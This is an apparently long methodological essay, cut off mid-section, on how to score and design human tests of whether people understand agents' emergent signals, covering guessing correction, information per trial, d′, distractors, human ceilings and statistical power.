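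In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) had people play a game in which a parent searches a grid for a lost child, who can send a token to indicate its location. The agents had learned nine tokens, each for a patch of the grid, and tokens that lay close together tended to stand for nearby patches. One group of participants saw the tokens in their learned arrangement, while the other saw the same arrangement of dots with the meanings shuffled, to stand in for a one-hot code. This is a better control than the language-model map because the two displays look the same and differ only in whether a token's position is related to its meaning.

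The researchers excluded 30 of the 106 recruits for unfinished sessions or failed attention checks. Among the rest, teams with the learned arrangement needed 12.74 steps on average to find the child, compared with 13.64 for teams with the shuffled one. The gain came mainly from rounds in which the person was the child and sent the tokens (13.09 steps compared with 14.54). When the person was the parent and had to read the tokens, the difference was not significant. Karten and colleagues suggest that human parents kept exploring after an unhelpful message, while the agent did not, which could have hidden some of the benefit of a readable code. Still, the 2021 test measured reading, and a meaningful layout did not clearly improve reading in this game.

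## Turning choices into a score

The 2017 survey and the 2021 test each produced a single percentage, 68% and 70%, where guessing would have given 50%. Researchers can convert this percentage into several other scores. With two images, the standard scores all rank tests in the same order, because each rises whenever accuracy rises. They differ in how much understanding they seem to show and in the accuracy they imply for a test with more images.

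### Correcting for guesses

Suppose that on every trial a participant either knows which image the signal refers to or picks one at random. If they know the answer on a share k of the trials and there are m images, they will be right on those trials and on one in m of the rest. Accuracy is then p = k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives accuracy corrected for guessing:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With two images, 68% correct becomes a score of (0.68 − 0.5)/0.5 = 36%, and 70% correct becomes 40%. Chance is always 0% and a perfect score is always 100%, however many images there are.

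The conclusion that people understood 36% of the words in the 2017 survey depends on the assumption that people either know a word's meaning or guess, which psychologists call the high-threshold model. Experiments on faint stimuli are evidence against this model. Participants say whether a stimulus was present, and some say yes more readily than others. If people either detected the stimulus or guessed, a plot of correct detections against false alarms would be a straight line. An account from the National Academies shows that the measured points fall on a bowed curve, and gives this as one reason for rejecting the model.

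Words like *fence* for a patch of land probably don't fit the model either. The word makes one image seem somewhat more likely, so the participant isn't guessing blindly but still doesn't know the answer.

### Information per trial

Another score measures how much a participant's choice would tell an onlooker who doesn't know which image is the target. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With two images, someone who is always right conveys 1 bit per trial and someone who guesses conveys none. Between these extremes, the formula is:

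information = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty the onlooker still has after seeing the choice. At 68% accuracy it is 0.90 bits, so the choice conveys only 0.10 bits. At 70% accuracy the choice conveys 0.12 bits, so it would take more than eight independent answers to convey as much as one answer from someone who is always right.

These numbers look much worse than 36% and 40%, though they come from the same choices, because the onlooker doesn't know which answers to trust. If participants knew the answer on 40% of trials and said they were guessing on the rest, their accuracy would still be 70%, but they would convey an average of 0.40 bits per trial.

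The formula therefore assumes that all trials are alike. It also assumes that people are wrong equally often whichever image is the target. The first assumption clearly fails for the 2021 test reported by Tucker and colleagues, where accuracy ranged from 49% to 79% across the five training runs. Applying the formula to each run and averaging the results gives 0.15 bits, a quarter more than the 0.12 bits from the combined figure.

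### Sensitivity and the number of images

Psychologists compare tests with different numbers of images using a measure called sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It comes from signal detection theory, which treats every judgment as a noisy measurement. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a person holding a 20-gram weight in one hand and an 18-gram weight in the other. The 20-gram weight usually feels heavier, but occasionally the 18-gram weight does, and a person who then picks it is reporting what they felt rather than guessing.

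In a selection test, the noisy impression is how well each image seems to fit the signal. The target fits better on average, but on some trials the distractor seems to fit better and the participant picks it. Sensitivity is the distance between the average fit of the target and that of the distractor, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A sensitivity of 0 means that people can't tell the two apart, and there is no upper limit (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

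With two images, the participant is right whenever the target's fit minus the distractor's fit is above zero. This difference has an average of d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because it contains the noise from both images. So accuracy is the share of a normal curve that lies below d′/√2, and turning this around gives:

d′ = √2 · z(p)

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution falls. When p is 68%, z is 0.468 and d′ is 0.66. When p is 70%, z is 0.524 and d′ is 0.74.

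With more images, the target has to beat every distractor at once. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give the general formula:

p = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

In this formula, x is a possible value for the target's fit, and φ(x − d′) is how likely that value is. Φ(x) is the probability that one distractor fits less well than x, so Φ(x)^(m−1) is the probability that all m − 1 of them do. The integral adds up the cases over every value of x.

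With d′ = 0.74, people who score 70% with two images should be right only about 26% of the time with ten. They understand the signal equally well in both tests, but with nine distractors instead of one, a wrong image is more likely to seem the best fit. The know-or-guess model instead predicts 46%, because people would still know the answer on 40% of trials and would guess correctly on one in ten of the rest.

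| Accuracy with two images | d′ | Ten-image accuracy predicted from d′ | Ten-image accuracy if people know or guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68% (2017 survey) | 0.66 | 24% | 42% |
| 70% (2021 test, all runs) | 0.74 | 26% | 46% |
| 79% (2021 test, best run) | 1.14 | 39% | 62% |

The predictions differ enough that a small experiment could decide between them. One group would see each signal with two images, and another group would see the same signals with ten. Neither the 2017 survey nor the 2021 test included this comparison.

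A score of 26% with ten images is well above the 10% expected from guessing. If errors are spread evenly over the nine distractors, it amounts to 0.15 bits per trial, slightly more than a score of 70% with two images. Scoring 70% with ten images requires a d′ of about 2.1, which corresponds to 93% with two. Two tests that both report 70% can therefore show very different degrees of understanding.

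Vision researchers face the same problem. *ASTEROID*, which describes a test of depth perception on a 3D tablet, compares its four-choice task with an earlier two-choice one. Both tasks defined a person's threshold as the depth difference needed to get 75% correct. Reaching 75% takes a stronger signal with four choices than with two, so the researchers had to correct the thresholds before comparing them. For d′, software makes this kind of correction easy. Knoblauch's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* documents a function for the statistics language R that calculates d′ from the accuracy and the number of choices.

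The accuracy of the conversion from 70% to 26% depends on its assumptions. One is that the impressions of fit follow normal curves with the same spread for targets and distractors, which can't be checked from a single percentage. Another is that the eight added distractors are each as hard as the first, and that all nine are independent.

This second assumption fails badly for photographs of animals and vehicles. Suppose participants can read only "animal" or "vehicle" from a signal, and read it correctly 70% of the time. On a pair with one animal and one vehicle, they score 70%. With ten images, one from each class in the 2021 test, participants who read the category correctly would still have to guess among six animals or four vehicles. Averaged over the ten possible targets, they would score only 14%, slightly above the 10% expected by chance and well below the predicted 26%.

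### Scores for single signals

A per-signal score is the share of people who choose the target when they see a particular signal. Comparing these scores shows how much signals differ in clarity, which an overall average doesn't show. For the 2017 survey, Lazaridou and colleagues reported two such scores, 10 out of 10 for *dolphin* and 8 out of 10 for *fence*.

With only ten answers per pair, luck can noticeably affect the score. If all ten people guess, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 45 have exactly eight right answers, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so the probability of scoring 8 or more by guessing is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. If people guessed on all 298 pairs, about 16 pairs would look clear by chance. About 16 others would look misleading, with at least eight people choosing the distractor.

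A perfect score is much harder to get by luck. Guessing would produce an average of about 0.3 perfect scores across 298 pairs, so the people who saw *dolphin* were very probably not guessing. But the perfect score does not show that *dolphin* was clearer than the other words. If every pair had been equally readable, with each person 68% likely to choose the target, about 99 pairs would have scored 8 or more and about six would have scored 10, leaving several perfect scores from which to pick an example afterwards.

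The full list of scores would show much more than the two examples do. The average would be 68% whether everyone understood 36% of the pairs and guessed on the others, or all the pairs were equally readable. But about 107 pairs would have perfect scores in the first case, compared with about six in the second. One line listing how many pairs got each score from 0 to 10 would have given strong evidence about which case was closer to the truth.

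Combining the pairs for each word helps a little. Most words in the survey had three pairs, and therefore 30 answers. People who were only guessing would get 20 or more of the 30 right about 5% of the time, so about five of the 98 words with 30 answers would still look fairly clear by luck.

Converting per-signal scores to d′ causes a further problem, because a perfect score gives a d′ of infinity. *Visual discrimination of optical material properties* describes a common fix from an online experiment in which people picked the odd one out. Each participant did each task once, so the researchers pooled everyone's answers to calculate accuracy for each task. They replaced any score of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. With ten answers, *dolphin* would count as 95% correct, for a d′ of 2.3, against 1.2 for *fence*. The 2.3 depends heavily on the fix, since 20 perfect answers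 instead of ten would give 2.8.

### Which side the target is on

All of these scores assume that someone who ignores the signal will be right half the time. This holds only if the target is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the target is on the left in 60% of trials, a person who clicks the left image every time to finish quickly scores 60%.

This mistake is easy to make with data from a referential game. In the 2017 game, the program always gave the sender the target first and the distractor second. A survey page that displayed the images in that order would put every target on the same side.

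The 2017 paper doesn't mention shuffling the images for the survey, but its statistical analysis suggests that the target changed sides. The regression predicted which image people chose from which image was the target. If the researchers coded the images by position and the target had always been on the same side, the predictor would not have varied and the regression could not have produced a result.

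Randomising the target's position stops a preference for one side from raising the score of people who ignore the signal, but the preference can still lower the score of people who understand something. Participants with a d′ of 0.74 would score 70% with no side preference. If they had a preference for the left image worth one standard deviation of fit, they would be right 89% of the time when the target is on the left and 43% when it is on the right. Their overall accuracy would be 66%, though they understand the signals just as well.

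Signal detection theory can correct for this if researchers report accuracy separately for each side. The formula becomes d′ = [z(p_left) + z(p_right)]/√2, which again gives 0.74 for 89% and 43%. The correction can be large. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people take a memory test in which they label faces as old or new. One is right 84% of the time and the other 74%, but both have a d′ of 2.0 because the second person says "old" too readily.

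The usual formula for d′ assumes that people don't prefer any response position, and with more than two options there are more positions they might prefer. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how well people recognise simplified sounds, had four response options and used a method that estimates a separate bias for each.

Shuffling positions doesn't remove a preference for one of the images. If one photograph is bright and the other is dull, people who don't know what the signal means may all pick the bright one, which gives a perfect per-signal score when the bright one is the target. A good check is to show the same pair with a signal the sender used for the other image. People should then switch their choice if they understand the signals, but not if they just prefer the bright photograph.

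### Measuring against the ceiling

Correction for guessing takes 100% as the best possible score. Often people couldn't reach that even with a human sender, because the images are too similar or the sender can't say enough. The ceiling is the accuracy people reach on the same images when another person writes the message. A score can then show how much of the distance from chance to the ceiling the agents' signals cover:

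share of ceiling = (p − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

When the ceiling is 100%, this is the same as correction for guessing.

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) measured a ceiling as part of a larger test in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*. Their agents learned to describe photographs in English, partly from 5,000 human descriptions and partly from playing with a growing collection of earlier partners, which was meant to keep them from settling into habits that only one partner could follow. In the games with people, the sender saw only the target and the receiver had to find it among ten images, so chance was 10%.

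Forty-five unpaid students took part in a controlled setting. Each agent sender played 1,000 games with human receivers, and each agent receiver played 400 games with human senders. Another 400 games, with humans in both roles, provided the ceiling.

Participants knew that their partner could be a person or an agent, but not which. This makes the comparison with the ceiling fairer, because people who know they are playing with a machine might try harder or less hard to make sense of an odd message. Participants also never played two games in a row with the same agent, because Gupta and colleagues didn't want them to learn an agent's private habits, such as always calling cats "onions". The score therefore measures how well people understand an agent on first contact, not how well they could understand it after playing with it for longer.

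Lazaridou and colleagues had taken a weaker precaution against the same problem in their 2020 study. They divided their senders into three groups of similar models and mixed the messages within each group, so people rated several senders in one session.

Gupta and colleagues show the results of the human games in bar charts without percentages. Their agents did better than agents trained with earlier methods, both as senders and as receivers, and came closest to the human pairs. They give percentages only for agents playing with each other. On a second collection of photographs, for example, agents trained with their method scored 79%, compared with 65% for agents that had learned only from human descriptions. These figures don't measure human accuracy, so the share of the ceiling remains unknown.

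The ceiling may be too high. To reduce noise, the researchers had five people respond to each human message and dropped the message unless at least four of the five games had the same result. They also dropped messages that differed too much from an existing caption. The first filter keeps messages that nearly everyone understood and messages that nearly everyone misunderstood, but messages that nearly everyone understood are usually far more common. If each person had an independent 80% chance of understanding any message, this filter would raise measured accuracy from 80% to 88%. The paper describes the filter only for messages from people. If the agents' messages did not go through it, the comparison makes the agents look worse than they were.

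The choice of ceiling can matter even more than how accurately it is measured. On difficult image pairs, the 2020 study measured a ceiling of 81% when the person choosing a caption couldn't see the distractor and 97% when they could. The 81% comes from only 50 games, but an automatic sender that picked a human caption at random also scored 81% over 400 answers.

The sender that had only learned to write captions scored 78% with people. That is (0.78 − 0.5)/(0.97 − 0.5) = 60% of the way from chance to the 97% ceiling, or 90% of the way to the 81% ceiling. The lower ceiling is the fairer comparison because this sender couldn't see the distractor either, so it did nearly as well as a person could have done with the same information. The best of the senders that wrote their own captions scored 86%, which is 116% of the way from chance to the lower ceiling. But this sender chose among its captions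 with the distractor in view, so it should be compared with the higher ceiling, and it got 77% of the way there. It scored higher than the first sender but fell further short of what was possible with the information it had.

Without a measured ceiling, the share for the 2017 survey could be almost anything above 36%. It would be 40% if the ceiling were 95%, and 82% if the ceiling were 72%.

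## How the wrong options change the result

Suppose agents use one token for all animals, and people have worked this out. When people see the token with photographs of a dog and a truck, almost all of them choose the dog. If a cat replaces the truck, they can only guess, and accuracy falls to 50%. The token, the target and people's understanding of the token are the same in both tests.

A test that mixes the two kinds of pair can produce any accuracy in between, depending on the mix. Human accuracy therefore depends on both the signal and its distractors, and is hard to interpret without knowing what the distractors were. In the 2021 test, every pair was of the dog-and-truck kind.

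### The same signals with easier and harder images

Real experiments show drops of a similar size. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, ran a two-image test with captions that computer programs wrote about cartoon scenes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a caption and chose between two scenes. One program described the target without seeing the distractor. Another drew 100 such captions and picked one mainly by how likely a simulated reader was to match it to the right scene. The researchers grouped the pairs by how many objects appeared in one scene but not the other:

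| Objects that differ | Human accuracy, distractor ignored | Human accuracy, distractor considered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 64% |
| 2 | 66% | 86% |
| 3 | 70% | 88% |
| 4 | 78% | 94% |

The simpler program scored from chance to 78%, depending on the pairs of scenes. If two scenes differ in only one object, a caption written without knowledge of the distractor will seldom mention that object.

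A trained receiver allows a cleaner comparison, because it doesn't get tired or improve with practice. Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, gave one receiver the same emergent messages about photographs and changed only the wrong images. With 31 wrong images drawn at random, the receiver found the target 98.8% of the time. With the 31 photographs most similar to the target, according to a separate image-recognition network, accuracy fell to 71.4%.

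Their results also suggest why larger sets are harder. Accuracy fell 49 points, to about 50%, when the set grew from 32 random images to all 5,000 photographs. It fell only about 21 points when the set grew from the 32 most similar images to all 5,000, although the same number of images was added. Much of the difficulty seems to come from a few lookalikes, which a small random set usually misses. A random draw of 31 distractors contains none of the target's 31 closest lookalikes about four times in five.

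People can lose their advantage even faster. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether crowd workers could tell what single units inside image-recognition networks respond to. Workers saw nine images that activated each unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more.

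At first, the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in a huge collection, and workers chose correctly about 80% of the time. The researchers repeated the test for two networks with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images instead of photographs. The units that people read best in the easy test did not reliably stay readable in the harder ones, so an easy test may not show which signals are clearest.

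Harder distractors also lower the best score we can expect. In *Colors in Context (2017)*, one person described a colour and another had to pick it out of three patches. Listeners were right 97% of the time when the wrong colours were very different from the target, but only 83% of the time when they were similar to it.

### Signals made for particular distractors

A sender who can see the distractors may adapt the signal to them. In *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication* (2019), Fan, Hawkins and colleagues paired up 192 people for a drawing game. One player sketched one of four objects, and the other tried to pick it out. The four objects came from different categories in some rounds (a bird, a car, a chair and a dog) and from a single category in others (such as four dogs).

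Sketchers spent 14 seconds on average when the categories differed and 30 seconds when they were the same. Viewers identified the quick sketches 99.7% of the time and the slower ones 87.9% of the time. Fan and colleagues then showed the same sketches to 112 new people, who had to find the object among all 32 in the experiment. These people identified the slower sketches more often, 54.2% of the time compared with 37.5% for the quick ones.

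So the first test makes the quick sketches look clearer and the second makes them look worse. Both results make sense, because a few lines are enough to tell a dog from a chair but not enough for a newcomer to tell which of eight dogs was drawn.

What the sender saw matters to anyone reusing emergent signals with new images. The sender in the 2017 survey had seen both images, so its word for a target may have depended on the distractor. If researchers showed that word with another distractor, they would be testing it where the sender might have used a different word. The sender in the 2021 test saw only the target, so researchers could have shown its tokens with any distractor.

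### The exact image and its class

A person can recognise what kind of thing an agent's sketch shows without knowing which photograph it came from. In *Learning to Draw*, Mihai and Hare (2021) trained a sender to draw a photograph with straight black lines and a receiver to match the drawing to the right photograph. Some agents learned only from success in this game. For others, the researchers added a perceptual loss, a training penalty that grows with the difference between a pretrained image network's responses to the sketch and to the photograph.

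In a pilot study, six people took the receiver's place. They played 30 games in each of five settings, with ten photographs per game and no feedback. The photographs came from a collection with ten classes. In three settings, the researchers drew them regardless of class, so a dog could appear beside other dogs. In the other two, each photograph came from a different class, and the agents had trained on such games.

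| Training | Lines in each sketch | Classes of the ten photographs | Agents | People, exact image | People, class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game only | 20 | Can repeat | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Game and perceptual loss | 20 | Can repeat | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% |
| Game and perceptual loss | 50 | Can repeat | 100% | 37.2% | 47.8% |
| Game and perceptual loss | 20 | All different | 83.3% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
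| Game and perceptual loss | 50 | All different | 90.0% | 38.9% | 38.9% |

In the first row, the agents won every game, while people scored slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. The perceptual loss raised human accuracy to 38.3% and slightly lowered the agents' accuracy.

The class column counts any photograph of the target's class as correct, which makes it easier to be right by luck. If the ten classes are equally common, the target and an average of 0.9 of the nine distractors will belong to that class, so a person who guesses will get the class right about 19% of the time. With only 30 games per setting, the true figure could easily be a point or two higher or lower.

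The 15.0% in the first row looks like a faint sign of understanding only when compared with 10% rather than 19%. Mihai and Hare write that even with these sketches, people were better at finding the class than the exact image, but guessing alone would produce a gap of about nine points.

The 55.6% for sketches made with the perceptual loss is far above 19%, so people recognised many of the classes. They may not have recognised anything more specific. In about 39% of games, the target would be the only photograph of its class, so recognising the class would be enough to find it. Averaged over all games, someone who knew only the class would pick the exact image 65% of the time.

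As a rough calculation, suppose that people recognised the class in 45% of games, chose at random among its photographs, and guessed blindly in the other games. They would get the class right 55% of the time and the exact image 35% of the time. People actually chose the exact image 38.3% of the time, so those sketches may have conveyed little beyond the class. For the sketches with 50 lines, the same calculation gives 30% for the exact image, and people scored 37.2%. The extra lines may have captured some detail of the particular photograph, but six people and 30 games are too few to be confident.

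The last two rows may seem odd because people should find the exact image more often when every photograph comes from a different class, since recognising the class then always identifies the target. With 20 lines they found it less often, 23.9% of the time compared with 38.3%. But the sketches were different too. Training on games with one photograph per class pushed the agents towards a kind of symbol for each class, which people may have found harder to read. To isolate the effect of the distractors, the researchers would have had to show the same sketches with both kinds of set.

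The agents' own scores also depend on the distractors. Agents that drew 50 lines found the target in 69% of games with 99 distractors, averaged over ten training runs. The pilot used nine distractors and sketches from one training run, and the corresponding agents won all of their games.

### Reading 31% correct among ten flags

Carmeli and colleagues also tested people with ten images. Fifteen participants read GPT-4o's descriptions of invented flags and tried to pick the right flag. GPT-4o had seen all ten. It used ordinary English in one condition and a concise language of its own invention in another. In the third, it was supposed to make its descriptions hard for outsiders to understand. The participants had no access to the invented languages and had to rely on their knowledge of ordinary language.

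They found the right flag 85% of the time with ordinary descriptions, 43% with the concise ones and 31% with those meant to be hard. A GPT-4o receiver that also lacked the sender's invented language did better, at 97%, 71% and 53%.

The drop from 85% to 43% overstates the effect of invented words, because the ordinary descriptions could have five words while the concise ones were limited to one, and a shorter limit alone reduces success. In another of the paper's experiments with flags, GPT-4o agents using ordinary language succeeded 94% of the time with a limit of five words and 78% with a limit of one. The researchers did not test people on single ordinary words.

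The 31% score no longer looks much worse than the 68% and 70% from the two-image tests once it is converted to an equivalent score for two images. The table below makes this conversion with the two models from the discussion of scoring. In one, people form a noisy impression of how well each flag fits the description, and in the other, they either know the answer or guess.

| Description | Human accuracy with ten flags | Calculated for two flags, noisy impressions | Calculated for two flags, know or guess |
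| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary English | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| Concise invented language | 43% | 82% | 68% |
| Meant to be hard for outsiders | 31% | 74% | 62% |

These two-flag figures are calculations, and nobody has measured them. The first model assumes that the nine wrong flags are equally easy to confuse with the right one and that people's impressions of them vary independently. If so, descriptions meant to be hard for outsiders would score about 74% in a two-image test, above the two results that researchers elsewhere have offered as evidence of understanding. If people instead either know the answer or guess, the score would be 62%, below both results.

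If flags share features, accuracy with two options could be even higher. Suppose that each description conveys only one colour, and that three of the ten flags, including the target, have it. People who understand the colour would find the target 33% of the time among all ten flags, but 89% of the time when choosing between the target and one other flag picked at random, because the other flag usually lacks the colour. A sender that saw only two flags might also describe them differently.

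### The dispute over adversarial images

Psychologists have argued over a closely related test. Adversarial images are pictures designed to make an image-recognition network give a wrong answer. Some look like abstract patterns or coloured noise, but a network confidently labels them "bagel" or "pinwheel". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess the network's label.

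Zhou and Firestone reversed the usual arrangement by showing participants one image and asking them to choose between labels. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 images, one at a time, each with the network's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47. They chose the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone saw this as a sign that people and machines respond to some of the same features.

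Shallow resemblance might be enough for people to pick the network's label. An orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel just because of its colour. A second experiment therefore used the network's second choice as the wrong label, such as "pretzel" for the bagel. In a third, participants chose from all 48 labels. They still agreed with the network more often than chance in both experiments.

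Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed Zhou and Firestone's conclusion. They first recalculated the results, because Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of participants who beat chance. In the experiment with 48 labels, 88% of participants beat chance, but on average they agreed with the network on only 10% of images. If blindfolded participants had been counted the same way, about 45% of them would have appeared to agree with the network.

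The researchers then ran their own experiments with new participants. In the first, people saw ten of the 48 images, each with four labels. One group got three wrong labels drawn at random, while the other got wrong labels for objects that shared some visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the researchers chose a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

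| Wrong labels | Number of labels | Chance | Agreement with the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at random | 2 | 50% | 74.2% |
| The network's second choice | 2 | 50% | 61.6% |
| All the others in the set | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Three at random | 4 | 25% | 49.8% |
| Three that resemble the image | 4 | 25% | 28.5% |

The first three rows come from Zhou and Firestone's experiments and the last two from the reply. With the same ten images, agreement fell from about twice chance to barely above chance.

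The choice of image mattered just as much. For each of ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues asked a separate group of people which of five adversarial images looked most and least like the labelled object. Participants agreed with the network well above chance on the images judged most like the object and below chance on those judged least like it, though the network was equally confident about both.

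The reply makes a good case that people were mostly using a general resemblance to rule out labels. That doesn't make 28.5% the true level of agreement and 74% an illusion, because anyone who can choose the best-fitting of the network's 1,000 labels as the wrong options can probably push agreement down to chance or below. This happened in a later experiment from the same paper, where people preferred the competing labels to the network's own. On many images, people did well against random labels, which test whether the image gives any clue to the network's answer. They mostly failed against close competitors, which test whether the image points to that answer alone.

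Zhou and Firestone tested the same images with two labels and with 48, so their data can also be used to check how scores convert between tests with different numbers of options. People scored 74% with two labels and 10% with 48. If they had either known the label or guessed, the score with 48 labels would have been 49%. If they had relied on noisy impressions, it would have been about 12%. The two tests had different participants, and choosing among 48 labels is more tedious than choosing between two, but these differences could hardly explain a score of 10% instead of 49%.

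This is some reason to prefer the noisy-impressions column for the flags too, and so to take the 74% seriously. The evidence is only indirect, because that experiment drew its wrong labels at random from a varied set, and flags with common colours and shapes may behave differently.

### Drawing and reporting distractors

Distractors should match the claim that a test is meant to support. If researchers want to show that people can tell which broad category a signal refers to, pairs such as a dog and a truck are fair. To show that people can tell which animal it refers to, researchers need to use other animals as distractors. To show that people can identify one particular photograph, they need to use other photographs of the same animal.

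Drawing distractors at random is a sensible starting point because it prevents researchers from picking convenient pairs. The paper must then describe the image collection, since two random photographs of everyday objects are much easier to tell apart than two of dog breeds. Most random pairs are easy, so a second set should pair each target with a similar image. If the sender received only the target, researchers can use the same signals for both sets. If it also received the distractor, they should have it generate a new signal for each new pair and report that they did so.

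Omoto and Taniguchi choose similar distractors by taking the images that a named network rates as closest to the target, a rule that others can repeat. But people may not find the same images similar as the network does. In one experiment, Dujmović and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking 20 people to name what they saw in each adversarial image and using the answers to guide their choice of competing labels. Researchers who test emergent signals could likewise ask a separate group of people which photographs are easy to confuse. They should settle the rule before they see any results, so that they can't adjust the distractors until the score suits them.

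A somewhat arbitrary rule for choosing the wrong options is still useful if the paper states it. For a virtual-reality test of pointing gestures by an animated character, *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents (2025)* placed two wrong positions 20 to 40 centimetres from each target. The paper acknowledges that this distance largely determines the difficulty and was not based on theory. Because the distance is stated, readers can see what the score refers to, and another team could repeat the test with 10 centimetres.

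Reusing images can let participants choose correctly without understanding the signal. If they know that each of 12 images will be the target once, they can find the last one by elimination. To prevent this, *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication (2026)* added four baskets that were never targets to the 12 that were. A two-image test that repeatedly shows the same few photographs needs a similar precaution, or at least should not make each photograph the target exactly once.

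The results should then be reported separately for each level of difficulty. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution (2025)* does this for human listeners in two colour datasets. As the wrong colours get closer to the target, accuracy falls from 97% to 83% in one dataset and from 96% to 90% in the other. Most of that difference is lost in the overall averages, 90% and 93%. Tests of emergent signals should report the human ceiling in the same way, since it will usually fall with difficulty too. Tests that score both exact-image and class matches need a separate chance level for each.

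For the token that means "animal", a report that separates results by type of wrong option might show that people chose the right image 98% of the time when the other image was a vehicle and 52% of the time when it was another animal. A reader can nearly work out what people think the token means from those two numbers, but not from their average, 75%, which almost any signal could produce.

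## How many answers, people, signals and trained agents are needed

Forty-seven answers are enough to distinguish a human accuracy of 70% from guessing, if the answers are independent. Distinguishing 70% from 66% takes about 2,130 answers in each of two groups. In the 2021 test, Tucker and colleagues made both comparisons with a total of 2,093 answers. But these came from only 253 workers, four pairs of image classes and five training runs, so they provide much less information than 2,093 independent answers would.

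### If every answer were independent

Both figures assume a power of 80%. Power is the probability that an experiment gives a statistically significant result when the effect it looks for is real. Researchers often call an experiment with power below 80% underpowered.

The number of answers needed to compare one accuracy with chance is:

n = [(1.96 √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − c)]²

Here c is the chance level and p is the true accuracy. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With c = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the expression in the outer brackets is 6.83, and its square gives 47 answers. The number of answers needed grows quickly as true accuracy approaches chance, to 194 at 60% and about 780 at 55%.

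To compare two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 70% and 66%, this gives about 2,130. The number is larger than for 70% and 50% because the gap is a fifth of the size and the formula divides by the square of the gap. There are also two noisy accuracies to estimate instead of one.

Many studies that ask people to judge language systems collect too few judgments. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers presented at a 2019 conference. Of the experiments, 69% tested 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. In the paper's simulations, an experiment with three workers and 100 items was underpowered unless one system beat the other by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A later survey, *Repairing the Cracked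 Foundation* (2022), gives 100 as the median number of texts in a human evaluation. It adds that many researchers lose further power by treating ratings such as "good" and "very good" as evenly spaced numbers. Selection tests avoid that problem because each answer is either right or wrong.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. Card and colleagues give the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of people prefer system B. A sample of 100 people has more than 80% power to detect this preference, while a sample of 25 has only about 30%. With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18, or 72%, choose B, so every significant result in favour of B overstates the true preference. If researchers ran many small selection tests and published only the significant ones, the published accuracies would also be too high.

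### What answers have in common

Answers in a selection test are rarely independent. A worker who misreads the instructions may get a whole series of answers wrong, and a confusing photograph will mislead many of the workers who see it. If one training run produces an unreadable code, all the answers about that run will be less accurate.

The loss of information depends on how many answers share a source and how alike they are. Statisticians call it the design effect:

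design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

In this formula, n is the number of answers in each cluster, for example the answers from one worker. The correlation ρ is 0 if answers from the same cluster are no more alike than answers from different clusters, and 1 if answers within each cluster are identical. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

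In the 2021 test, 198 workers gave the 1,496 answers about the agents' maps, an average of about 7.6 each. If answers from the same worker had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 1.7, and the 1,496 answers would be equivalent to about 900 independent ones. That loss is tolerable, but it would be larger if a few workers had given most of the answers.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows how significance tests are affected by ignoring that the same people rated many items. The researchers repeatedly drew samples from real sets of human ratings and compared two simulated models, one of which they had made slightly worse. In one set, the same 123 people had rated all 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers ignored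 who had given each rating, and 0.045 when they took this into account. In another set, the same few people had rated comments in batches of 20. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

In the 2021 test, correlation among answers from the same run is a bigger worry than correlation among answers from the same worker, because each run has about 300 answers. Even a correlation of 0.01 within runs would produce a design effect of about 4.

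### The 2021 result by answers and by runs

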